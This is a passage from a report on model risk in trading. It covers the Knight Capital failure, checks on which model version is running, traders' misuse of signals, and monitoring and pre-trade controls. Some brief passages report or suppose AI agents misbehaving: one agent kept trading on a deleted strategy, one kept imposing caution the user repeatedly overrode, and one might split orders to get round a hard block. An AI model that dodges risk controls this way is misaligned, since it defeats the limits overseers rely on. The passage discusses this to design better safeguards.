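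Prosecutors allege that, before his models were approved, Wu tested them on datasets that misrepresented how they would perform after release. Locking the parameters would not have prevented this, because the test results would already have been misleading. A firm can reduce this risk by having someone other than the modeller choose the test data and run the final test.

### The old code at Knight Capital

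The changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months. At the US broker Knight Capital, a faulty software installation cost over $460 million in 45 minutes of trading. The software was a router, which takes a customer's order and sends smaller orders to exchanges until it has filled the whole quantity. It followed fixed rules and learned nothing. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

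1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded. Without that count, Power Peg could not tell when an order was complete. Knight did not test it again.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
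4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required it.
5. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares the router had already traded.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Its loss was about 7% of the combined positions. Some of that loss probably came from Knight's own trades moving prices against it. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

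Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight's attempted repair made things worse. During trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped sending the flag, but incoming orders still carried it. The seven servers still had Power Peg, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth. If the servers had been sharing orders equally, the faulty code would have gone from handling an eighth of the orders to handling all of them.

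Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first under the market access rule. That rule requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

### What carries over to AI

An AI system can fail through an incomplete installation, just as Knight's router did. If a firm runs a model on eight servers and updates only seven, an eighth of its decisions may come from the old model. A check of one server chosen at random would miss the problem seven times out of eight. The fault could also last longer than at Knight, where millions of unwanted orders made it obvious that something was wrong. An outdated forecasting model would send orders of normal size and frequency, and traders might mistake the difference for a change in the market.

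Restoring only part of an old version is also dangerous for AI trading systems. Suppose a firm updates a model and the program that calculates its inputs, and the new program measures volatility per day instead of per year. If the firm then restores only the old model, its volatility inputs will be about one sixteenth the size of those it was trained on (1/√252 for 252 trading days). Both parts may have passed their tests without ever being tested together.

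Unused material can cause trouble in AI systems too. The DXRG agent that kept trading on a deleted strategy is a small example. Old model files and prompts pose a similar risk if a live system can still reach them.

Reviewing a change is harder with AI. An experienced programmer who compared Knight's servers could have seen that one of them contained different instructions. A reviewer who compares two sets of neural-network parameters sees only long lists of different numbers, and has to run the new model to find out whether it will buy more or less.

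### Checking which version is running

The size of Two Sigma's parameter files need not have been an obstacle. A standard program can calculate a fingerprint, or hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character fingerprint, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. The secure file can hold the fingerprint while the parameters stay in a larger database.

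1. At approval, the firm records the fingerprints of the code, parameters, settings and prompt, along with the versions of the data feeds and any outside model.
2. Before trading starts, and at intervals afterwards, each server calculates the fingerprints of the files it is actually using.
3. If one differs from the approved record, the server stops trading or alerts someone who can decide what to do.
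4. Only a person who cannot edit the model may change the approved record.

Comparing the fingerprints of the live and approved files would have exposed both the parameter changes at Two Sigma and the missed server at Knight. It would not have revealed the dormant fault in Power Peg, because a fingerprint shows only whether a file has changed. A file that already contained a mistake when it was approved will still match.

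A firm can also check behaviour directly by storing a set of past inputs with the orders the approved version produced, then running the same inputs through the live system and comparing the orders. With an XGBoost model, the outputs should normally match, so any real difference means something has changed. In the example with three stocks, setting d to zero changes the positions by a total of $560,000, or 78% of the original $720,000. The replay would reveal this on the first day, whether or not the change made money.

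For an agent built on a language model, some differences between runs are normal even at a temperature of 0. Suppose two runs of the approved version agree 85% of the time, and a change lowers agreement with that version to 75%. With about 126 stored situations in each comparison, the expected drop would equal two standard errors, so a firm that treated only larger drops as a warning would still miss the change about half the time. More situations make the check more reliable, and each one requires only another call to the model.

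### Changes made by outside suppliers

Even if a firm locks its own files, the developer of the language model it uses can still change the trading system. Developers often offer both a dated version, which is meant to stay fixed, and a general name, which they occasionally switch to a newer version. An agent that uses the general name can change overnight without any action by the firm. The dated version avoids this until the developer retires it, and then the firm must switch models or stop trading.

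Public evidence of trading losses from such updates seems to be lacking, so the size of the risk is hard to judge. Small changes to the prompt altered the trades of DXRG's agents, which gives some reason for concern. A new model may respond differently to the same prompt, so corrections written for one model could be useless or harmful with the next. Firms therefore need to approve the prompt and model together. Before switching, a firm can run the new model alongside the old one on the same inputs, without letting the new one send orders.

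Data suppliers can cause a similar problem by changing a format. If a feed starts reporting the input in basis points when the model expects per cent, the numbers become 100 times as large. In the strategy with one signal, a typical position of $200,000 would become $20 million, which a limit on order size should stop. A change from per cent to decimal fractions would shrink the position to $2,000. No limit on size or losses would catch that, and the system would almost stop trading and would give no error message.

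The effect also depends on the model. A decision tree might split coins by whether they rose more than 2%. If the feed now reports a 5% rise as 0.05 instead of 5, every ordinary rise falls below the threshold, and the tree no longer separates strong coins from weak ones. A language model might flag the odd number, or it might write a plausible explanation for it and trade.

Checking that incoming data has the right format and falls within its usual range would catch most of these faults, but would miss wrong data that looks realistic. In October 2011, ten months before the router failure, Knight used test data for a weekend exercise. One of its trading desks was still generating price quotes from that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Test prices can pass checks of format and range, but a comparison with a second, independent feed would probably have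 revealed the problem. Knight responded with measures for that system, including a new item on its checklist, and the SEC criticised it for not reviewing its controls more broadly.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that a firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it obtains from third parties. This standard is hard to meet for a firm that rents a language model, because the firm cannot inspect the model's parameters and may learn little about how an update changed them.

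### When small changes become a material change

No firm can repeat every test after every edit, so the rules focus on material changes. *Management of material changes*, an article in the UK version of the regulation on algorithmic trading, requires a person chosen by senior management to review any proposed material change to the live trading environment. The review must happen before the change is made, and its depth must suit the size of the change. The word "proposed" fits changes the firm plans itself better than it fits a model update that a supplier makes without telling the firm first.

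ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Read literally, this definition covers almost every parameter change. ESMA's examples are more practical and include using an algorithm in a new market, changing a risk threshold, replacing a data feed and retraining a model. Firms still have to decide how large a difference in behaviour requires a full retest.

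A numerical threshold helps only if the firm compares each new version with the last one it approved. Suppose a firm treats a change as material when it alters positions by more than 5%, and a monthly recalibration makes them 4% larger each time. If the firm compares each version with the previous month's, no change reaches the threshold, and after a year the positions are 60% larger (1.04¹² = 1.60) without anyone having reviewed them. ESMA warns that small changes can accumulate in this way. Comparing with the last approved version would put the second recalibration over the threshold, at 8.2%.

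Small changes in random directions partly cancel out, but twelve changes of 4% still typically add up to about 14% (√12 × 4%), well over the threshold. For scheduled retraining, a firm could approve the procedure in advance and let a new model start automatically only if its positions on the stored inputs stay close to those of the last approved version.

The average difference can also be small when some individual differences are large. A change that alters positions by 5% on average might alter every position by 5%, or it might double one position in 20 and leave the rest unchanged. If the doubled positions all occur in market crashes, the second change is far more dangerous. The stored inputs should therefore include days with extreme prices or missing data, and the reviewer should check the largest differences as well as the average.

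A very low threshold for review delays repairs, and modellers who wait weeks for approval of a minor correction have a reason to bypass the procedure. Matching the depth of the review to the size of the change gives them less reason to do so. An automatic comparison may be enough when positions barely move, but a change that reverses trades or raises leverage needs a second person and a new test before it goes live.

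## How traders misread and misapply model signals

A firm can use fingerprints and replays to confirm that it is running the model it approved, but these checks don't cover what traders do with the output. Traders can lose money on sound signals by reading more into them than the model predicted, or by following only the ones that seem right.

### What a signal means

A signal is a prediction of one quantity over one period, for assets like those in the training data. The XGBoost system's signals, for example, did not include a trading cost, a position size or a reason.

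A rank contains less information than a forecast. In a falling market, the XGBoost model may predict losses for all ten of its coins, so the top-ranked coin is the one with the smallest predicted loss. A trader who thinks the top rank means a predicted rise will buy it. The ranking also doesn't show whether the predicted returns of the first and tenth coins differ by 5 percentage points or 0.05.

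In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week. Across 1,283 of these rankings, the model gave the most weight to the latest returns, but the stocks tended to reverse their recent moves, so the ones it ranked highly tended to do worse.

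A trader can also apply a signal to the wrong period. In the strategy with one signal, a signal of 1 predicts a return of 0.2% the next day, with noise of 2% a day. If the signal contains no information about later days, holding the position for 21 trading days still gives an expected gain of 0.2%, although a trader might expect 21 × 0.2% = 4.2%. The noise over that period grows to 2% × √21, or 9.2%, so the ratio of expected gain to risk falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

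A model trained on ten large coins will also produce a number for a small memecoin, and that number looks just like the ones for the large coins. But the memecoin's price swings may be far larger than any in the training data. A firm can guard against this by recording the range of each input in the training data and withholding the signal when an input falls outside that range.

Traders can easily overvalue agreement between signals. A signal that is right 53% of the time has odds of 0.53/0.47, or 1.13 to 1. When three independent signals of this quality agree, the odds are 1.13³, or about 1.43 to 1, which is a 59% chance of being right. If all three are based on the same pattern in the same prices, they are in effect one signal, and the chance is still 53%. Asking several chatbots for a second opinion has the same weakness, because their forecasts tend to overlap heavily.

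Traders can also misread a model's explanations. Many tools list the inputs that contributed most to a prediction, but this list describes how the model works, not what moves the market. Suppose a model learned from years in which high trading volume usually came with good news, so it predicts a price rise when volume is high. If volume jumps because a large index fund has to rebalance, the tool will give the same explanation even though there is no news. A trader who believes that volume itself lifts prices won't notice that the good news is missing.

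A language model's explanation may not describe the model correctly, as DXRG's test of coin names showed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models give advice on many subjects in the same voice, so a user who can't check the advice has little basis for judging it.

### When a score is a probability

Models that predict whether a price will rise often produce a score between 0 and 1. Traders can read a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of a rise only if the model is calibrated, meaning that the price rises in about 60% of the cases with that score. A model can rank opportunities well without being calibrated. For example, halving every score's distance from 0.5 turns 0.6 into 0.55 and 0.8 into 0.65 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

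To check calibration, the modeller groups predictions on new data by score and counts how many in each group were right. This takes more data than traders tend to expect. Distinguishing a signal that is right 53% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, at two standard errors, takes about 200 predictions with similar scores. Distinguishing the 53% signal from a coin toss takes about 1,100. A trader's memory of the last 20 trades is almost no help, because a 53% signal will get at least 12 of 20 (60%) right about a third of the time.

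Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's calibration. They gave it ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for the expected return in the next month, with a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. Across 500 randomly chosen cases, the range contained the actual return about 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same ten years of returns would have contained it 78% of the time. The model's average forecast was 2.0% a month, compared with an actual average of 1.12%.

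Returns were above the range more often (19%) than below it (11%). A trader who relied on these ranges would therefore have been surprised most often by large gains, which are dangerous for anyone betting on a fall. Rewording the prompt did little to correct the ranges. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a firm can find out only by testing the model it uses.

### How overconfidence makes a good signal lose money

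Calibration matters most when a trader decides how much to bet. The Kelly rule, which the engineer John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes capital grow fastest over many bets. For an even bet, in which the trader either gains or loses the amount staked, the average growth per bet is:

average log growth = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

The best stake is f = 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning and f is the share of capital staked. A signal that is right 53% of the time supports a stake of 6%, but a trader who believes it is right 60% of the time will stake 20%. The table shows the results of different stakes when the signal is actually right 53% of the time.

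| Stake | Hit rate that would justify it | Average log growth per bet | $100 after 250 bets at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 51.5% | +0.14% | $140 |
| 6% | 53% | +0.18% | $157 |
| 12% | 56% | 0.00% | $100 |
| 20% | 60% | −0.82% | $13 |

The trader in the last row expects growth of 2.0% per bet but loses 0.8%, even though the signal works exactly as well as in the second row. Each bet has a positive expected profit of 1.2% of capital, but one win and one loss at this stake turn $100 into $96 (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Because wins and losses are nearly equal in number, that shrinkage outweighs the small edge. After 250 bets, a typical trader who starts with $100 has about $13. The average over all possible outcomes is almost $2,000 because a few extraordinarily lucky runs raise it.

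When the edge is small, growth as a share of the maximum is approximately k × (2 − k), where k is the actual stake divided by the stake that maximizes growth. Betting half that stake gives about three quarters of the maximum growth, while betting double gives roughly none. A trader who is unsure of a signal's hit rate therefore has good reason to bet less than the stake calculated from it.

The approximation also applies to strategies whose returns fade. A published stock predictor tends to earn about half of what the original study reported. If the volatility of those returns stays the same, a trader who applies the Kelly rule to the published figure takes positions about twice the right size. On average, that trader's capital won't grow, even though the predictor still works.

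Gains and losses on real trades are rarely the same size. A signal can be right 53% of the time and still lose money if its average loss is larger than its average gain, or if fees exceed its profits. Positions held at the same time may also rise and fall together, and then the right stake for each is smaller than if it were held alone.

### What selective overrides cost

A trader who sizes every position correctly can still waste a signal by choosing when to follow it. Fund managers have a formula for the cost:

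information ratio = transfer coefficient × skill × √breadth

The information ratio resembles a Sharpe ratio but measures returns relative to a benchmark. Skill is the correlation between the model's forecasts and later returns, and breadth is the number of independent bets per year. The transfer coefficient is the correlation between the model's target positions and the account's actual positions, after adjusting for risk.

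With a skill of 0.05 and 900 independent bets a year, a trader who follows the model exactly has an information ratio of 1 × 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. The next table shows how overrides change this ratio. It assumes that signals follow a bell curve, that the model's positions are proportional to them, and that the trader has no useful information beyond what the model already uses. The strongest 32% are the signals more than one standard deviation from zero.

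| What the trader does | Transfer coefficient | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every signal | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Ignores the weakest 68% | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| Ignores a random 32% | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| Reverses a random 10% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Ignores the strongest 32% | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Ignoring the strongest third of the signals hurts performance far more than ignoring the weakest two thirds, because the strongest third produces 80% of the model's expected profit. People are also most likely to reject these strong signals, for example when the model recommends buying heavily during a crash. A trader could follow only the weakest two thirds of the recommendations, believe they had tested the model fairly, and lose more than half of its information ratio.

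Compromising between the model's portfolio and the trader's own also lowers the transfer coefficient. A trader who starts with an unrelated portfolio of equal risk and moves halfway towards the model's has a coefficient of only 0.71. Cutting all the model's positions in half, by contrast, leaves the coefficient at 1, because the account still holds the same mix of bets at lower risk.

### Why people abandon models that make mistakes

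Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to use a superior algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants predicted how well business students had done, and in the other two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were 15% to 29% larger than a statistical model's in the first task and 90% to 97% larger in the second.

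Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a person's (their own, in most of the studies). Some first saw the model's results from practice rounds, which made them less likely to choose it. Of the 741 who saw both the model's and the person's results, 610 had seen the model do better, but even they chose it less often than participants who had seen no model results. The difference between these two groups was significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

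This seems to be because people judge a model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's results. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

Traders have many chances to act on this tendency, because a signal that is right 53% of the time is wrong on nearly half of all trades. Over 250 trades, it will produce about three losing streaks of five or more, and a trader may abandon it during any of them.

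The participants were mostly students and online workers, and none of the tasks involved markets. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) used an online game closer to investing, in which people received investment advice from a human expert or an algorithm. Adoption started at 56% for the expert and 57.7% for the algorithm, and by the seventh day the algorithm was 16.3 points ahead. After the advice failed, adoption of both advisers fell back to roughly its starting level, so the algorithm's fell further.

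A trader may also have a career reason to override a model, since someone who always follows it may have trouble justifying a bonus. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which a worker can follow or override an algorithm's forecast. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, only highly skilled workers would ever override it, so an override would be a sign of skill. Less skilled workers would then have a reason to override it too, and the paper shows that this makes efficient use impossible.

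In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A firm could let traders change each position by up to 10%, for example, which may make them more willing to follow its model. If every position moves up or down by 10% at random, the transfer coefficient stays above 0.99, so the firm loses almost nothing even if the adjustments are worthless.

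### When people follow too readily

The opposite error is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to place an order 100 times too large because a data feed changed its units. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system raised no alert.

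Adding more alerts solves only part of the problem. People stop using a system's output when it gives frequent false alarms, and a trader can dismiss a real warning, as one at Citigroup did before a mistaken sale in 2022.

People may be more likely to trust a system too much when it is reliable, because checking it rarely reveals an error. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which recruiters screened job applications less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Figures from medicine or recruitment are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often traders make this mistake, and there is little public evidence from professional traders.

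### What investors do with AI advice

Experiments mostly find that investors follow AI advice only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive portfolio from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one that GPT-4o had produced from the same information. Participants could then revise their original choices.

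Participants didn't know which of the two AI models had advised them, and about 37% of the difference between the models' recommendations carried over into their final portfolios. About 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and those who did typically moved about halfway toward the recommendation. The aggressive advice led to higher expected returns and higher risk, with no detectable difference in Sharpe ratio.

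Yang and colleagues studied professionals as well as customers. At a large German savings bank, 27 bankers each assessed ten personal loans as investments, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. The bankers had the final say. Their final recommendations on whether to invest matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate overall. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few bankers the 95% interval runs from roughly −8 to +2 points. The bankers' judgement is therefore unlikely to have improved accuracy much, and it may have reduced it.

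The bank's customers then received advice on ten loans, with a chance of keeping the profit from one of their decisions. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when told that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% when told it came from an AI alone. They followed it about as often when told it came from a human alone as when told it came from both. A follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable but didn't convince them that the advice was more accurate.

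A trial by the Ontario Securities Commission, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, found a much weaker effect. Canadians divided a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, bonds and cash after receiving a suggestion from a human, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. They followed the human using an AI tool most closely, deviating from that suggestion 9% less than from the human's and 6% less than from the AI's, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

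The Ontario trial also shows how easily agreement with advice can be mistaken for influence. In the first round, the unsound suggestion was to hold 20% in cash, but participants tended to choose about that much whatever advice they received. They therefore appeared to follow bad advice more closely than good advice. The researchers ran a second round with a different suggestion and a group that received no advice. A trading firm has the same problem when it measures how often traders accept a model's recommendations, because the traders would have made some of those trades anyway.

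In both the Korean and German experiments, people made their own choice before seeing the advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists this procedure among ways to reduce over-reliance, so investors who see an AI's recommendation first may follow it more closely. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of generative AI users in which 35% said they let a language model make the final decision on whether to buy or sell a stock.

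### Whether confidence scores and explanations help

There is only weak evidence that showing a model's confidence helps a trader decide when to follow it. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted others' incomes with an AI's help. They trusted the AI more when it displayed higher confidence, but there was no evidence that the confidence scores made their decisions more accurate.

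Explanations can increase overreliance on a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a study of more than 1,500 participants in which people who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. They did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the confidence score. In the Korean pension experiment, half of the participants also read a short rationale for the recommended portfolio, but the rationale had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the recommendation.

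These results are less contradictory than they look. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A trader can quickly check whether a signal relies on an old price or a number in the wrong unit, so an explanation that shows the inputs may well help the trader catch such faults. No one can check in advance whether a stock will rise next week, so explaining that forecast mainly makes it more persuasive.

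Even with good probabilities, a trader still has to decide what position to take. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) used a stock-trading simulator that showed an AI's probabilities for a rise, a fall or little change, along with explanations. Participants started with 1 million yen and traded for 45 simulated days. Positions chosen by a reinforcement-learning model earned 90,000 yen, more than most participants made. The test used a single price history, so the model may have been lucky, but the Kelly example shows how costly it can be to convert probabilities into positions poorly. A firm can instead have software convert calibrated scores into positions, with a cap on size.

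### Where human judgement adds value

Human judgment still has value, so traders need not simply obey the model. The best evidence of that value comes from stock analysts. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI that predicted share prices 12 months ahead from company disclosures and economic data. It beat 55.9% of the price forecasts that analysts made between 2001 and 2018, but not the other 44.1%.

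Much of the analysts' disadvantage came from bias rather than ignorance. When Cao and colleagues used machine learning to remove predictable biases from the analysts' forecasts, the corrected forecasts beat the AI 48.2% of the time. Analysts did better than the AI on small and rarely traded companies, companies in financial distress, and companies whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents or brands. The published version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), reaches a similar conclusion about when people have the advantage.

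The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs. The combined model beat the AI alone in 55.8% of cases. It also avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the AI's. For a trader using leverage, avoiding a few very large errors may matter more than a small improvement in the average forecast.

In this test, a machine set the weight of each analyst's forecast. The analysts did not review the AI's answer and decide whether to overrule it, so the result supports using human views as an input more than it supports letting humans override the AI. There is also some evidence that analysts can use AI well themselves. Analysts improved relative to the AI after new data, such as satellite images of shop car parks, became available. The gains were mostly at brokers that had hired people with AI skills.

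The formula for the information ratio shows why it matters how a trader combines their own judgment with a model's signal. Suppose the model has a skill of 0.05 and the trader has an independent skill of 0.03. With the best weights, their combined skill is √(0.05² + 0.03²), or 0.058, which raises the information ratio over 900 bets from 1.50 to 1.75. If the trader instead replaces the model's view entirely, the ratio falls to 0.03 × √900, or 0.90, even though the trader is just as skilled.

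*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that people may not choose the best forecasting model but often avoid the worst, and that managers have successfully corrected poor statistical forecasts. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that recommendations from simple prompts were only slightly better than chance, but improved when researchers gave the models a clear analytical structure and had people check the results repeatedly. A trader who knows that a company's accounts are wrong, or that a merger has made its price history irrelevant, has a good reason to override the model's signal.

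To find out whether overrides help, a firm can record the model's recommended position, the trader's position and the trader's reason for each override, then compare the profits of the two positions. Even if the trader's decisions have an information ratio of 0.9, it takes almost five years to show that the ratio is two standard errors above zero. The firm can use the same log to check much sooner whether overrides cluster on the strongest signals or follow losing streaks, which would suggest that the trader is acting on discomfort rather than knowledge.

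### A cautious agent and a trader who wanted risk

Some traders override a model because they want more risk, not because they disagree with its forecast. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* described Jake Nesler, a 29-year-old software engineer who spent two and a half weeks teaching a Claude-based agent how he thought about trading. He then gave it a simulated $100,000 account.

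The agent kept choosing shares in large, established companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to push it towards riskier trades. According to the report, language models learn this caution from the large amount of conventional financial advice in their training data. The agent's preference was therefore not a tested prediction that risky trades would lose money, nor was it evidence that Nesler's trades would do better.

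After these changes, the account, which held no real money, gained about 7% in 30 days while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5%, but it fell as much as 22% below its peak. An S&P 500 fund with leverage of about 1.6 would have earned the same 7% before borrowing costs. A 22% drawdown within a month suggests that monthly returns had a standard deviation of about 18%, so a lead of 2.5 percentage points could easily be luck.

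Nesler was free to choose how much risk to take, as DXRG's users were with their sliders and written strategies. But each time he pushed the agent, he changed the system he was testing. The 30-day result came from the agent and his interventions together, so someone who downloads his published code would get only part of what produced it.

He didn't recommend using it with real money. He gave the agent about $30 to bet on Kalshi, a prediction market, and it eventually lost everything, despite winning about 60% of its trades on Bitcoin's price range. At a 60% win rate, a contract that pays $1 loses money on average if it costs more than 60 cents. Contracts that cost less can still ruin an account that stakes too much on each one.

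## How live trading models are monitored and stopped

The risk manager of a live trading model must watch for two problems. The forecasts may have stopped predicting returns, which can take years to establish. Or the system may be sending orders nobody intended, which is much easier to spot but can lose more in an hour than weak forecasts lose in a year.

### How long returns take to show that a model has failed

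Suppose a firm designed a strategy for an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, but the strategy has lost its edge and the true value is now zero. The risk manager wants a test that condemns a sound strategy only 5% of the time and notices a worthless one 80% of the time. After T years, the measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√T. A one-sided 5% test raises the alarm when the measured ratio is 1.645 standard errors below the design value, and an 80% chance of noticing requires a further 0.842. The time needed is therefore:

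years = ((1.645 + 0.842) / fall in Sharpe ratio)²

| Designed Sharpe ratio | True Sharpe ratio now | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 11 years |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.75 years |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 8 months |
| 6 | 0 | 2 months |

A strategy that has lost half its edge, as published stock predictors typically do, could run for a decade before traders could confirm the decline from its returns. They could detect it within a year only in very profitable strategies or ones that have started to lose heavily.

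Scoring each forecast separately doesn't shorten the wait. For the model with a skill of 0.05 and 900 independent bets a year, the same test needs (2.487 / 0.05)², or about 2,470 bets, which again takes 2.75 years. With 9,000 independent bets a year, it would take just over three months. But bets on ten coins that all follow Bitcoin are far from independent, so a trading log can contain much less evidence than the number of bets suggests.

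The calculation also assumes that the risk manager tests only once. If the manager repeats the test every month, the chance that a sound strategy fails at least once rises far above 5%.

### Measures that reveal faults within minutes

Some faults show up immediately in how the system trades. If a system sends an average of ten orders a minute, at random moments, it will send 30 or more in the same minute only about once in 40 years of trading days, so a single such minute is strong evidence that something has changed. Real orders cluster when markets are busy, so a practical threshold has to be higher, but a fault like Knight Capital's, whose router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, would still exceed it.

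Position sizes need no statistics at all. If the approved leverage is 3 and the account shows 6, one reading is enough. Concentration takes a short calculation, because an account can stay within its total limit while its money moves into one asset. A common measure is the effective number of positions:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared portfolio shares)

Ten equal positions give an effective number of 10. If one position grows to 55% of the portfolio and the other nine shrink to 5% each, the effective number falls to 3.1, although the account still holds ten assets.

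Slippage varies a lot from order to order, so a change in it takes somewhat longer to detect. Suppose it averages 2 basis points with a standard deviation of 10, and then a fault in the execution software raises the average to 5. The same kind of test would need about 70 orders to detect the increase. A system that places 200 orders a day would reach that number in a morning, but one that places ten a month would take seven months.

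None of these measures shows whether the forecasts still work. In the strategy with one signal, positions looked normal even after the slope had halved. The measures also can't reveal a subtle change like the one at Two Sigma unless the firm compares the positions with those of the approved version.

### An alarm that adds up small shortfalls

A cumulative-sum alarm is a way to test continuously without condemning every sound strategy sooner or later in its first bad month. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for checking factory output. Each day, the risk manager updates a tally:

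new tally = old tally + k − x, or zero if that is negative

Here x is the day's return divided by its usual standard deviation, and k is halfway between the average x of a sound strategy and that of a worthless one. For a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, the sound strategy's average x is 1.5 / √252, or 0.094, so k is 0.047. The tally tends to drift down while the strategy works and up once it stops working. Because the tally never goes below zero, years of good results can't offset a later decline. The alarm sounds when the tally reaches a chosen threshold.

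The next table gives approximate averages, assuming daily returns follow a bell curve. The delay starts on the day the strategy loses its whole edge, and the table assumes the tally is zero on that day.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 months | 4 months |
| 20 | 3.9 years | 1 year |
| 30 | 13 years | 1.8 years |
| 40 | 39 years | 2.6 years |

A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. False alarms also become more frequent as a firm runs more models. A firm that runs 20 sound and unrelated models with a threshold of 20 will have a false alarm about every ten weeks.

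The method works much better on measures that update quickly. In the slippage example, a threshold that gives one false alarm per 10,000 orders would detect the rise from 2 to 5 basis points after an average of about 114 orders.

### Safeguards from the first trade to the shutdown

Monitoring only detects problems, so firms combine it with automatic limits. The earliest safeguard is a pilot, and firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) sent small trades to the live market and examined them closely before trading at full size. A pilot is good at catching faults that affect every order, such as a reversed sign or a wrong unit, but is likely to miss rare ones. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, a pilot of 100 trades has about a 10% chance of revealing it. Small trades also don't show the market impact of large ones.

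Position limits cap what the system may hold, so they catch a slow build-up of individually harmless orders. The firm has to choose carefully whether to limit the total or the net position. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales totaled about $6.65 billion, but they largely offset each other, so a limit on the net position of about $350 million could have missed most of the problem. Position limits also don't prevent the system from buying the wrong asset in a permitted amount. A limit on leverage can force a fund to sell into a falling market.

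Pre-trade controls check each order before it leaves the firm. A hard block stops the order, and a trader can't override it. A soft block only warns the trader, who can go ahead anyway. EU rules require hard blocks on price, order value, order volume, the number of messages to the exchange, and repeated execution of the same strategy. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well, with lower thresholds.

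These checks must cover both the original order and the pieces an execution algorithm cuts it into. If a trader orders a million shares by mistake and the algorithm sends 1,000 orders of 1,000 shares, every piece passes a limit of 5,000 shares per order. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order too, and to compare the running total of the pieces with the original order's size. Tracking that total is also an obvious way to guard against a loop like Knight's.

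Pre-trade controls can't recognise a bad order of ordinary size, so if a model sells when it should buy, its orders pass every check. When a system runs unattended, there may also be nobody to see a soft block's warning. An agent built on a language model might respond to a rejected order by splitting it into smaller ones. ESMA says that traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting orders, and the same restriction has to apply to software agents.

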